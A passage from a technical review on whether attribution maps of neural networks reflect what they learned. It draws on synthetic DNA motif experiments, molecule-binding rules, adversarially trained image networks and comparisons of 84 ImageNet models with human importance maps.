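| Training | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.41–0.45 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons) | 0.32–0.39 | 0.81–0.89 |
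| Penalty on large weights | 0.45–0.52 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Random noise (low) | 0.79–0.82 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.89 |

All of these networks were nearly perfect at the task, so test accuracy cannot explain the differences in the gradient maps. The integrated-gradients maps show that the networks without regularisation had learned the right feature, so their gradient maps misrepresented them. The same work elsewhere gives a score of only 0.12 for the gradient maps of unregularised networks, which is no better than chance, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Adebayo and colleagues prefer noise to adversarial training because they found that adversarial training lowered performance on real data.

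### Choosing networks by the consistency of their maps

Biologists who work with real DNA do not know the right answer, so they cannot calculate a signal-to-noise ratio. They usually pick the network with the best accuracy on held-out data. Majdandzic and colleagues propose choosing among accurate networks by how consistently their maps highlight the same patterns. A real motif should recur in the maps of many sequences, whereas noise should differ between sequences.

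Their simpler measure counts six-letter words. In each map, they keep the top 10% of positions and a small margin beside them, and count the words found there. They then compare each word's frequency p among the highlighted positions with its frequency q in all the sequences, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

If the maps highlight random letters, p and q are about equal for every word, so the KL divergence is close to zero. Suppose all words are equally common in the sequences, but ten of the 4,096 possible words make up half of the highlighted words, in equal shares, and the other half is spread evenly over the rest. The KL divergence is then about 2.3, using natural logarithms. It can be calculated without knowing which ten words are the real motif.

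The other measure uses the scores of all four letters at each position. It applies the gradient correction for DNA, then averages the scores over three neighbouring positions, which gives each position a direction in three-dimensional space. If a network has learned clear motifs, many positions in different sequences should point the same way. The measure is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of directions and a blurred version of it.

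To find out whether consistency could stand in for the right answer, they compared both measures with the signal-to-noise ratio on the synthetic DNA. They saw a general trend for each, though not a perfect match, and no correlation between the ratio and test accuracy. The averages for the 26 combinations of training method, first layer and batch normalisation give the following correlations with the ratio:

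| Measure | All 26 | 13 with ReLU | 13 with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AUC | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Consistency of words | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Consistency of directions | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Much of the success of the measure based on directions, which looks best overall, comes from separating exponential networks from ReLU networks. It is almost no use for choosing among ReLU networks, where consistency of words works better. Consistency of words had a higher correlation with map quality than test accuracy did in every column, though the difference was small for ReLU networks.

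Test accuracy was also more informative among ReLU networks than the overall result suggests. These correlations are uncertain because each is based on only 13 averages. The average test AUCs also range only from 0.973 to 0.983, which limits how much accuracy could predict. Majdandzic and colleagues excluded networks below 0.97, so their experiment cannot show whether a much less accurate network would have worse maps.

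They also applied the measures to 26 existing networks trained on real data about which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins. The most accurate network's predictions had a correlation of 0.686 with the measurements, and its consistency of directions was 0.257. Another network had a lower correlation, 0.596, but a higher consistency, 0.529. In the examples they inspected, attribution maps from the more consistent networks showed known motifs more clearly.

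Consistent maps can still be wrong, because a network that used the same shortcut in every sequence would also highlight a recurring pattern and score highly. Majdandzic and colleagues note that a network that has learned a few motifs well can also score higher than one that has learned many. Consistency is therefore better for rejecting networks with noisy maps than for proving that the rest have learned the right motifs.

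### Where accuracy and map quality rise together

Differences in accuracy seem to be more informative when they are large. Krismer and colleagues wrote software that generates sequences according to chosen rules, trains networks on them and checks whether the attribution maps recover the rules. Under the simplest rules, each class has its own motif, while under harder ones, all classes contain the same motifs and differ only in their order or spacing.

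They first tested six versions of a small network with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalisation and dropout, on training sets of different sizes. All six approached perfect accuracy with enough data, but those with batch normalisation needed up to 100,000 more examples. The network with dropout after each hidden layer learned most efficiently and had the best predictions and the best recovery of the planted rules.

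Krismer and colleagues compared a basic network with one whose design suited the task. They simulated DNA containing the motifs of the proteins SOX2 and POU5F1, with zero to three letters between them. The basic network had one fully connected layer and no built-in bias towards local patterns. The other was a convolutional network with 11-letter filters, which were long enough to cover both motifs and could detect the pair at any position. The convolutional network was much more accurate on both simulated data and real binding data. When the networks were trained on the real data, the convolutional network's integrated-gradients maps fell almost entirely on the two motifs, unlike the basic network's.

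In these cases, the less accurate networks had not learned the rule properly, so they were unlikely to produce good attribution maps. Once several networks classify almost every sequence correctly, a further small gain in accuracy does not necessarily mean that one relies more on the motifs.

A more realistic simulation in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2022) supports this. Prakash and colleagues took 400-letter stretches of real human DNA, located the known motifs in each, shuffled the DNA and put the motifs back in their original places. Negative sequences could contain the same motifs as positive ones, so a network also had to learn which motifs occur together and where.

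They repeated this for five cell types and trained two existing designs, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, on each dataset. The task was much harder than the earlier ones, with test AUCs of 0.795 to 0.845 for DeepSEA and 0.767 to 0.806 for Basset. DeepSEA had a higher AUC for every cell type, by about 0.02 to 0.04, and also produced the best maps.

The two networks also differed in design and in their earlier training on real DNA, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. Prakash and colleagues scored the maps on the 10,000 sequences in each dataset that DeepSEA most confidently classified as positive, which may have favoured DeepSEA.

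The result also depended on the attribution method. Grad-CAM maps were worse for DeepSEA than for Basset, although DeepSEA was more accurate. Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight, so a filter's response counts equally wherever it occurs and whatever is next to it. DeepSEA's first-layer filters are only eight letters long and often detect fragments of motifs, whose importance depends on their neighbours. Basset's are 19 letters long and can detect a whole motif. Someone who used only Grad-CAM on the first layer could conclude that higher accuracy had made the maps worse.

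### How biased data let molecules pass without the rule

In drug discovery, researchers train models to predict whether a small molecule will bind to a protein. A correct attribution map would show chemists which groups of atoms to keep when they modify the molecule. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (Sundar and Colwell, 2020) tested such maps using invented binding rules. Under one rule, a molecule counted as active only if it contained a benzene ring, an alkyne (a triple bond between carbon atoms) and a hydroxyl group (oxygen and hydrogen). Each of the four rules had its own set of 600 active and 600 inactive molecules from a public database.

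Sundar and Colwell used naive Bayes, logistic regression and random forests, which are all simpler than neural networks. Each model received a molecule as a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries recording which small fragments it contained. To make a map, they searched for subsets of entries sufficient to keep the model's score almost unchanged, then marked the corresponding atoms. They divided each map's similarity to the planted rule by the similarity of a map from the same model trained on random labels, a control like the one for images.

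Many of the models had very high test AUCs, but their maps matched the rule poorly. Logistic regression tended to miss atoms that belonged to the rule, and random forests tended to highlight atoms that did not. Sundar and Colwell used these errors to design molecules by hand that fooled the models, so the errors in the maps reflected a real fault in the models. In the protein experiments, by contrast, the networks had learned the right feature and the gradient misrepresented it.

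The same problem affects neural networks. Sundar and Colwell cite *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry* (2019) as evidence that even high-performing models often do not learn the correct rule. In that paper, McCloskey and colleagues analysed graph convolutional networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds instead of a list of fragments.

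A model can score so well without learning the rule partly because of how researchers choose inactive molecules. Suppose that 60% of the molecules in a database contain benzene, 30% a hydroxyl group and only 3% an alkyne, independently of one another. If the inactive molecules are chosen at random, a model that checks only for an alkyne would get about 97.5% of them right, along with every active molecule, for an accuracy of almost 99%. New test molecules chosen in the same way would not reveal the mistake.

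Something similar happened in the real dataset. Benzene was part of the rule but was not among the 20 features most strongly correlated with activity, while some features outside the rule were. Sundar and Colwell therefore added decoys, inactive molecules that contained two of the three required groups. In the invented example, if a third of the inactive molecules had benzene and an alkyne but no hydroxyl group, the accuracy of the alkyne-only model would drop to about 83%, and it would have to learn more of the rule to regain its accuracy. The decoys improved the actual models' attribution maps, mainly because the maps missed fewer relevant atoms.

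The models still highlighted irrelevant atoms, especially those in ethers, which have an oxygen atom between two carbon atoms. Ethers were not part of the rule, but they often occur in the same molecules as benzene rings and alkynes. Sundar and Colwell found many such associations in a random sample of four million molecules from the database, so the rule had not caused them. When they adjusted the correlations in their dataset for these background associations, the strongest that remained were between the three groups in the rule.

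Better training data would therefore help more than a small gain in test accuracy. Sundar and Colwell suggest that chemists working on a real protein could test molecules that contain only some of the fragments found in molecules known to bind it.

### Current DNA models

The planted-motif experiments mostly used convolutional networks, while newer models of DNA also include transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of a sequence. Many of these newer models, such as Borzoi and AlphaGenome, predict the results of many biological experiments at once. In a February 2026 review, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues write that gradient maps can still be unstable even when a model performs strongly on held-out data, because training rewards accurate predictions and not a smooth response to small changes in the input.

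They also report that comparisons of architectures rarely find one that is clearly best, and that well-tuned convolutional networks sometimes match transformers. Broad searches over designs and settings routinely yield several models with similar accuracy. Researchers therefore often have to choose among similarly accurate models, the situation in which accuracy was least informative in the synthetic experiments. This evidence about the newest models is indirect, because the review does not compare their attribution maps with planted motifs.

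According to Nagai and colleagues, test accuracy can be misleading for DNA models. Researchers commonly train on some chromosomes and test on others, but similar sequences occur on different chromosomes, so a model can score well on the test set without being able to handle unfamiliar sequences.

Out-of-distribution accuracy has a more direct connection to maps made by in silico mutagenesis. Let f(x) be a model's output for a sequence x. One version of the method, used by Prakash and colleagues, gives position i the score

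sᵢ = −(1/3) Σ [f(x with letter b at i) − f(x)]

where the sum runs over the three letters b that could replace the original one. Each score depends on three predictions for altered sequences. If the model predicts the effects of these changes correctly, the map will be correct too. If it is accurate only on natural sequences, the map may be wrong even though the method has faithfully reported what the model predicts. Nagai and colleagues make the same point more generally, warning that misleading interpretations may result from a model's poor generalisation and not from the method used to explain it.

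### The limits of planted features

A good network does not always need every planted position. In Koo and Ploenzke's task, positive sequences contained up to five relevant motifs, although three were enough. A network could ignore two of the five and still give the right answer. A faithful attribution map would then omit those two motifs, which would be scored as an error.

Random DNA also contains motifs that nobody planted. The exact word CAGATG should appear by chance in about one in twenty 200-letter sequences, and approximate copies should be more common. It is reasonable for a network to respond to these copies, but the scoring treats them as background, a limitation Koo and Ploenzke acknowledge. Even a perfect network might therefore not get a perfect score, though this may have little effect on comparisons between networks, since all of them are scored on the same sequences.

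Simple rules can also make an attribution method look better than it is. Prakash and colleagues noticed that a method based on Grad-CAM had done well in an earlier simulation, where a network only had to detect one motif with a six-letter core. An eight-letter filter can recognise that core on its own, so it did not matter that Grad-CAM does not account for context. The method did poorly once the networks had to combine several motifs.

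The correct answers were uncertain even in the more realistic simulation. Prakash and colleagues used software to find the motifs in real DNA, but proteins may not bind to some of them because the surrounding DNA is unsuitable. They suggest this could be one reason in silico mutagenesis scored slightly below the best method, since it may have correctly given low scores to motifs that had no effect.

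Most planted-motif experiments also leave out the kind of shortcuts that mislead models in hospitals. The background is random in both classes, and the test sequences come from the same generator as the training sequences. These experiments can therefore compare attribution maps with test accuracy, but they cannot show whether a network that generalises better to a new laboratory or cell type produces better maps. The evidence on adversarial robustness is also indirect, because Majdandzic and colleagues compared training methods but did not report how well each network withstood an attack.

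Krismer and colleagues argue that failure on synthetic data is more informative than success. A model design that cannot learn a simple rule from clean data is unlikely to do better with noisier or scarcer measurements, whereas one that performs well on both simulated and real data may still have learned different rules in each.

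## Image experiments that compare standard and adversarially trained networks

On synthetic DNA, adversarial training improved attribution maps in some experiments and worsened them in others. On photographs, it changes gradient maps enough for anyone to see. Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to this in 2018, when they published gradient images alongside their theory of why robust networks rely on a few clear features.

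### What the gradient images showed

The experiments used networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and ImageNet photographs of nine groups of animals, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. For each dataset, they compared a standard network with adversarially trained ones. Some of these were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit how far any single pixel can change, and others against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The images show the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with respect to each pixel.

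The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people notice in a picture. Tsipras and colleagues only rescaled the gradient values and clipped the extremes, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get recognisable patterns from standard networks.

In a second demonstration, they repeatedly altered an image to raise the loss, going far beyond the limits used in training. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With a robust network, it often looked like a picture of another class. This test differs slightly from an attribution map, which scores the parts of the existing image. The altered image shows which features would push the network's prediction towards another class.

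The evidence in both cases was a set of example pictures. Tsipras and colleagues did not score the gradients against human annotations of what mattered in the images, and they called the experiments "only exploratory". A later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), still treated the idea that robust networks are easier for people to understand as an unconfirmed hypothesis, though much research already relied on it.

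### Robustness without adversarial training

If recognisable gradients come from robustness itself, they should also appear in networks that became robust in some other way. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing. A smoothed network classifies many noisy copies of an image and averages the results:

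f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε) over random noise ε with standard deviation σ

A tiny change to x hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it hardly alters the average. For each image, one can calculate a distance within which the prediction will almost certainly not change.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a 50-layer ImageNet network with noise of σ = 0.5 and altered photographs to raise the network's score for a chosen class. The altered photographs resembled that class, as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with a standard one. More noise makes a network more robust but less accurate. A large σ also tended to produce one coherent object, while a small σ scattered fragments over the image. Even the better images could lack overall coherence; one showed a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

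Some of this improvement may come from averaging. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the gradient map of a smoothed network's score is the SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. But the underlying network was also trained on noisy images, and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) shows mathematically that such training has a gradient-aligning effect. Etmann and colleagues, who made their networks robust by penalising sensitivity, concluded that clearer maps are a general property of robust networks rather than a side effect of adversarial training.

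Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found that a network does not need to be very robust. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of four strengths:

| Largest pixel change in training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under a 4/255 attack | Accuracy under an 8/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
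| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

In the examples shown, the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks matched the image well. This included the weakest network, which an 8/255 attack fooled more than 95% of the time. Its ordinary test accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the standard network's, so that difference cannot explain why its gradients were recognisable and the standard network's were not.

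### Do the highlighted pixels predict the label?

A map can look sensible even if the network has learned nothing. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, therefore devised a test, DiffROAR, that does not depend on how a map looks. It has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
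3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Compare the two new networks' test accuracies:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy(top k%) − accuracy(bottom k%)

A random ranking scores about 0. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients contain more information about the label than those with the largest. The new networks are necessary because the masked images are unlike the images used to train the original network.

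Shah and colleagues applied the test to four datasets, and the results for standard networks ranged from fair to worse than random. A simple standard network had positive scores on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), but on pictures of clothing the ranking was no better than chance. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever k was below 40%.

The adversarially trained networks scored much higher on all four datasets, and stronger attacks during training raised their scores further. The advantage also held for other network designs on CIFAR-10. At k = 20%, three standard networks scored about −5, 1 and 2 percentage points, while adversarially trained versions scored roughly 15.

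DiffROAR shows which pixels carry information about the label, but the original network may not have used that information. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the new networks learn the same features as the original. The positions of the remaining pixels can also reveal the label. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the remaining pixels form the shape of a bird whatever their colours. A high score also doesn't imply agreement with experts. In the pneumonia X-rays, a map that highlighted the metal token could score well because those pixels help predict the label.

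### A block that cannot matter

To find out what went wrong in the standard networks, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern in every image, so it provides no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Srinivas and colleagues later adapted this design.

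Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Blanking out the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were relying on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit, a difference that could not be seen from test accuracy.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps were highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To check, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top, and the maps then highlighted only the digit. They also ruled out leftovers from the random starting weights, which in theory can persist in a gradient, because gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated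 with them.

The networks trained with the digit always at the top had cleaner attribution maps but generalised worse. When the digit moved to the bottom, their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing. The networks trained on both positions could recognise the digit in either place, but their maps were misleading.

A simplified example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an image consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are zero. A network can find the label by adding the first five numbers. The gradient of this sum is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are zero in any given image. It correctly shows that a −1 in one of those four positions would change the answer, but it does not show which position determined the answer for that image.

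Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can end up with this pattern. If training converges, it leads to a classifier that separates the two classes by the largest margin. They show that at least one such classifier has a gradient that is the same size at every position where the signal can occur and zero everywhere else. Standard networks they trained on the ten-number problem behaved the same way.

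Adversarial training removes the leakage because a network that adds up all five numbers is easy to attack. In the experiment, an attacker could change each number by 0.35, which can shift the sum by 1.75, more than enough to reverse the label. Suppose the network instead ignores any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and counts only the excess beyond that range. The attacker then cannot make an empty position count, and the real signal keeps a size of at least 0.65, so it still counts. Both rules are 100% accurate on ordinary data, but the second has a gradient of 1 at the signal and 0 elsewhere. The adversarially trained network's map also singled out the signal.

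Five methods besides the input gradient, including integrated gradients, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion, also highlighted the uninformative block in standard networks but not in robust ones. In medical images, lesions appear in different places in different patients, so leakage could make a map highlight healthy tissue where other patients have lesions, even if the network has learned to recognise lesions correctly.

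### Do interpretable gradients make a network robust?

If robustness and human-like gradients have a common cause, training a network to have such gradients might make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tried this by adding two terms to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − λ₁ cos(g, t) + λ₂ ‖g‖

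Here g is the gradient of the correct class's score and t is a target map. The first new term rewards the network for pointing its gradient in the same direction as the target, and the second penalises large gradients. The targets were SmoothGrad maps, usually from an adversarially trained network. As controls, Noack and colleagues used maps from a standard network and maps whose pixels they had scrambled. They also trained a network with only a penalty on the size of its gradients. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

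| Training | Test accuracy | Small ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Target from a standard network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Scrambled target from a robust network | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Intact target from a robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
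| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

A scrambled map means nothing to a person, but under the 4/255 attack it still provided about 62% of the benefit of an intact one. Noack and colleagues attribute this to smaller gradients, which limit how much a tiny change in the input can change the output. Under the stronger 8/255 attack, the scrambled map provided only 13% of the benefit, so the pattern mattered more. On handwritten digits, robustness declined steadily as they scrambled more of the pixels.

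The useful targets came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied which features are safe to use without becoming more interpretable in any deeper sense. Noack and colleagues argue that copying doesn't fully explain the result, because SmoothGrad targets, which look clearer to people, mostly worked better than raw gradients from the same robust network.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided this circularity by creating target gradients without a robust network. The simplest targets pointed from each training image towards an image representing another class, such as the average of that class's training images. A more principled method used a diffusion model to estimate the Bayes-optimal gradient, the direction that makes an image look more like a given class.

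On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network with standard training had 0% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack. Training with class averages as targets raised this to 47.25%, and diffusion targets raised it to 55.39%, not far below the 60.82% of a network trained against such attacks. Giving the alignment term more weight made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust. Ganz and colleagues judged the gradients by eye because, they write, no quantitative measure of perceptual alignment existed.

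Their result supports a link in both directions, but the average picture of a class is very different from an expert's concept, because it includes the typical background and does not isolate the feature that distinguishes one class from another. Their main comparison also has no scrambled target, so some of the gain may come from smaller gradients, as it did for Noack and colleagues.

*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that networks also become more robust when trained with human-marked object boxes or outlines in place of attribution maps, and that finer and stronger maps bring a larger improvement.

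### Recognisable edges and expert concepts

A gradient that traces edges may still miss what an expert looks for. In a chest X-ray, the ribs and heart have much sharper edges than the faint patch that pneumonia leaves in the lung. A map of those edges would look like a chest but overlap poorly with a radiologist's outline of the pneumonia.

Aggarwal and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that robust networks produce better attribution maps by an external standard. They trained networks to recognise bird species, fitted a box around the highlighted area of each map and compared it with a box a person had drawn around the bird. A fitted box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the drawn box was above 0.5. The last column is calculated from their figures by division.

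| Training | Test accuracy | Correct boxes, all images | Correct boxes, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.1% | 60.4% | 62% |
| Weakest attack | 78.7% | 77.9% | 78% |
| Medium attack | 75.9% | 74.6% | 74% |
| Strongest attack | 70.0% | 69.9% | 72% |

The standard network was the most accurate but located the fewest birds. Among the robust networks, however, the more accurate ones located more birds. Agreement therefore rose and then fell as training attacks became stronger. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared gradients with the output of a diffusion model.

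These scores are still only weak evidence about whether the maps match expert concepts. A birdwatcher may tell two species apart by the beak or a stripe on the wing, but a map that highlights any part of the bird can produce a correct box. Aggarwal and colleagues also do not report how often a fixed box in the middle of the photograph would be correct, so we can't tell how far above chance the scores are.

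*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also compares a standard and a robust network using object boxes, but acknowledges that it is naive to assume everything inside a box is relevant. Its geometric explanation for the robust network's clearer maps is that ordinary attribution methods better capture that network's nearby decision boundaries, where the prediction would change. It also reports better localisation from attribution methods that use these boundaries directly. If changing the method can improve a map's score, a robust network's higher score does not necessarily mean that the network has learned different features.

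Other evidence suggests that the features do differ, though not always in the way an expert would want. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) finds that robust networks respond to larger structures and are less sensitive to fine texture. This should help when the concept is a shape, but it could hurt when it is a fine texture, as it may be in a tissue slide. The type of attack matters too. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, describes a comparison in which training against ℓ2 attacks was better for emphasising important features, and training against ℓ∞ attacks was better for identifying unimportant ones.

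*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) examined occlusion maps of skin lesions. The standard network's map was uninformative because it also responded to the margins of the image. Most of the robust networks' maps were incoherent as well, but the network trained at attack strength 4.5 highlighted the lesion in every example. The evidence is again a few pictures, and when researchers try several attack strengths, one may look good by luck. The paper warns against extending the result to all robust networks.

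### The cost in test accuracy

In most of these experiments, the networks with the more recognisable gradients were less accurate on ordinary test images:

| Images and source | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Aggarwal and colleagues | 90.9% | 87.3–91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Ganz and colleagues | 93.6% | 82.5–86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Noack and colleagues | 95.0% | 76.0–90.3% |
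| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Ganz and colleagues | 74.4% | 52.9–58.1% |
| STL (5,000 training images), Ganz and colleagues | 82.6% | 54.9–55.0% |
| Birds, Aggarwal and colleagues | 81.1% | 70.0–78.7% |

The loss in test accuracy varies with the attack, the dataset and the network. Mouton and colleagues found a similar loss for medical images. Someone who chose between a standard and a robust network by test accuracy would therefore usually pick the one with noisier gradients.

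Adversarial training sometimes raises test accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it did so when training data was scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but that the benefit disappeared as they added more data. Scarce data does not guarantee a benefit, since accuracy fell sharply on STL, which has only 5,000 training images. Ganz and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, on CIFAR-10. Diffusion targets made it robust and raised its test accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8%, probably because they kept a flexible network from overfitting a fairly small dataset.

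The networks that best withstood attacks were not the most accurate on out-of-distribution data. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers and tested them on handwritten digits. Accuracy on the handwritten digits was 54.0% for the standard network, 76.0% after the weakest adversarial training and 69.3% after the strongest. Adding a little random noise to the training images did almost as well as the weakest adversarial training, at 74.7%. When they trained on one set of handwritten digits and tested on another, weak adversarial training raised accuracy from 75.1% to about 82%, but the strongest lowered it to 74.0%. Weak adversarial training thus improved both the appearance of the gradients and accuracy on unfamiliar digits.

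## Comparisons of many image models with human importance maps

In most of the experiments on photographs, researchers compared a handful of networks and judged their attribution maps by eye or against boxes drawn around objects. Fel and colleagues scored 84 networks by how closely their maps matched the parts of each photograph that people had marked as important for recognising the object. The best match came from a network of moderate accuracy, and the most accurate network scored little more than half as well.

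### Agreement across 84 networks

Most of the 84 models were convolutional networks. The others included ten vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, and 13 networks trained to be robust to noise or adversarial attacks. Fel and colleagues used the weights each network's developers had published.

They computed importance maps for all 84 networks using the input gradient, which works the same way on each network and has no settings to tune. They scored the maps on ImageNet test photographs by rank correlation with the human ClickMe maps, divided by the agreement between people (0.66).

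DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, recognised 85.8% of the test photographs but reached only 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which recognised 63%. Agreement therefore rose and then fell as accuracy increased. All of these values are low, and without the division by 0.66, the best correlation is 0.25 and ConvNeXt's is 0.15. Since only half of the networks beat the fixed average map, differences among the rest may mostly reflect how strongly their maps favour the middle of the picture.

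People marked animals' faces and the working parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps consistently included more of the surroundings.

Fel and colleagues found a similar decline with maps from the two-person game Clicktionary, which cover only 200 of the test photographs but are more reliable. Across networks, agreement with one game's maps had a correlation of 0.77 with agreement with the other's.

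### Recognising animals from the most important parts

Two observers can rely on the same part of a picture but use it differently, so Fel and colleagues ran an experiment that needs no attribution maps. They took greyscale photographs of five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle, revealed between 1% and 100% of the parts that Clicktionary players had found most important, and filled the rest of each image with noise. Each of 199 participants saw a picture for 0.4 seconds and had to decide almost at once whether it contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and their answer counted as "animal" if their top class was any kind of animal.

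This gave a curve for each observer showing how quickly accuracy rose as more of the important parts became visible. The more accurate networks again tended to be less like people. BagNet-33 had the most human-like curve.

BagNet-33 had scored only 22% on ClickMe, so the most human-like network differs between the two tests. Across the networks, similarity to people in this experiment had a correlation of 0.51 with ClickMe agreement but only 0.21 with Clicktionary agreement. The latter was not statistically significant, even though the experiment used Clicktionary's maps. The experiment shows fragments of objects on noise, which are unlike anything in ordinary training. A network could do badly because these pictures are unfamiliar, even if it uses the same parts as people in normal photographs.

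### Does higher accuracy lower agreement?

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of accuracy, because the more accurate networks also tended to be newer and larger, with different architectures and often more training data. Any of these differences could have changed the networks' maps. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a later analysis from the developers of ClickMe, reports that among the less accurate networks, agreement with human maps was related to training data and training routine.

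The result also concerns only test accuracy. Fel and colleagues think recent networks may have surpassed people on ImageNet by using better features than people do. They think it equally likely that these networks partly exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. If so, the drop in agreement would correctly indicate a problem with the networks, and a comparison based on out-of-distribution accuracy, which they did not make, might give a different result.

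The attribution method may also put some architectures at a disadvantage. Fel and colleagues checked one vision transformer with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. The rollout maps had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps, while the same network's gradient maps had an agreement of 28.7%, or a raw correlation of about 0.19. Even if 0.393 is already divided by the agreement between people, it is slightly above DenseNet-121's 38%, the highest score any of the 84 networks reached with gradient maps. However, attention rollout does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

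An older result from Linsley and colleagues shows the same sensitivity. They made maps from the strength of activity in a network's last layers, and the maps from an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, scored about 63%. With Fel and colleagues' figure for agreement between people, the score would still be about 55%.

Fine noise in the gradients does not seem to explain the decline. When Fel and colleagues shrank all the maps by a factor of 4 or 16, which averages out such noise, the more accurate networks still agreed less with people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* used smoothed gradients and also found a steep drop among the most accurate networks. It attributes the drop to reliance on features such as background textures and statistics of the whole image.

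The human maps have their own bias. In ClickMe, the partner that had to recognise the object was VGG16, an older convolutional network. Players may have learned to mark whatever helped VGG16, which would favour similar networks. Clicktionary has no such partner and showed a similar decline, so this bias cannot fully explain the decline. Both games also record how ordinary people recognise everyday objects, while ImageNet requires networks to distinguish many breeds of dog. To identify a breed, a dog expert might point to the coat or the shape of the ears, where most players would paint the face. A network that learned the expert's features would agree less with the human maps.

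### Robust networks and newer models

None of the 13 robust networks in the 2022 comparison matched the human maps better than DenseNet-121, which was trained in the ordinary way. Fel and colleagues give no separate average for the robust group. In the 2025 analysis, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps best, accounting for about half of their variance. Agreement fell among networks more accurate than that ResNet-50.

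The change may come from the smoothing or from a different choice of networks. Adversarial training usually lowers test accuracy, so a robust network ranking first fits both the decline in agreement as accuracy rises and the clearer gradients seen in earlier experiments. But this is only one network, and its lead does not show how much of its agreement comes from robustness. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) also links robustness to agreement with people, using 1-Lipschitz networks. These are robust by design because their output can never change by more than the input does.

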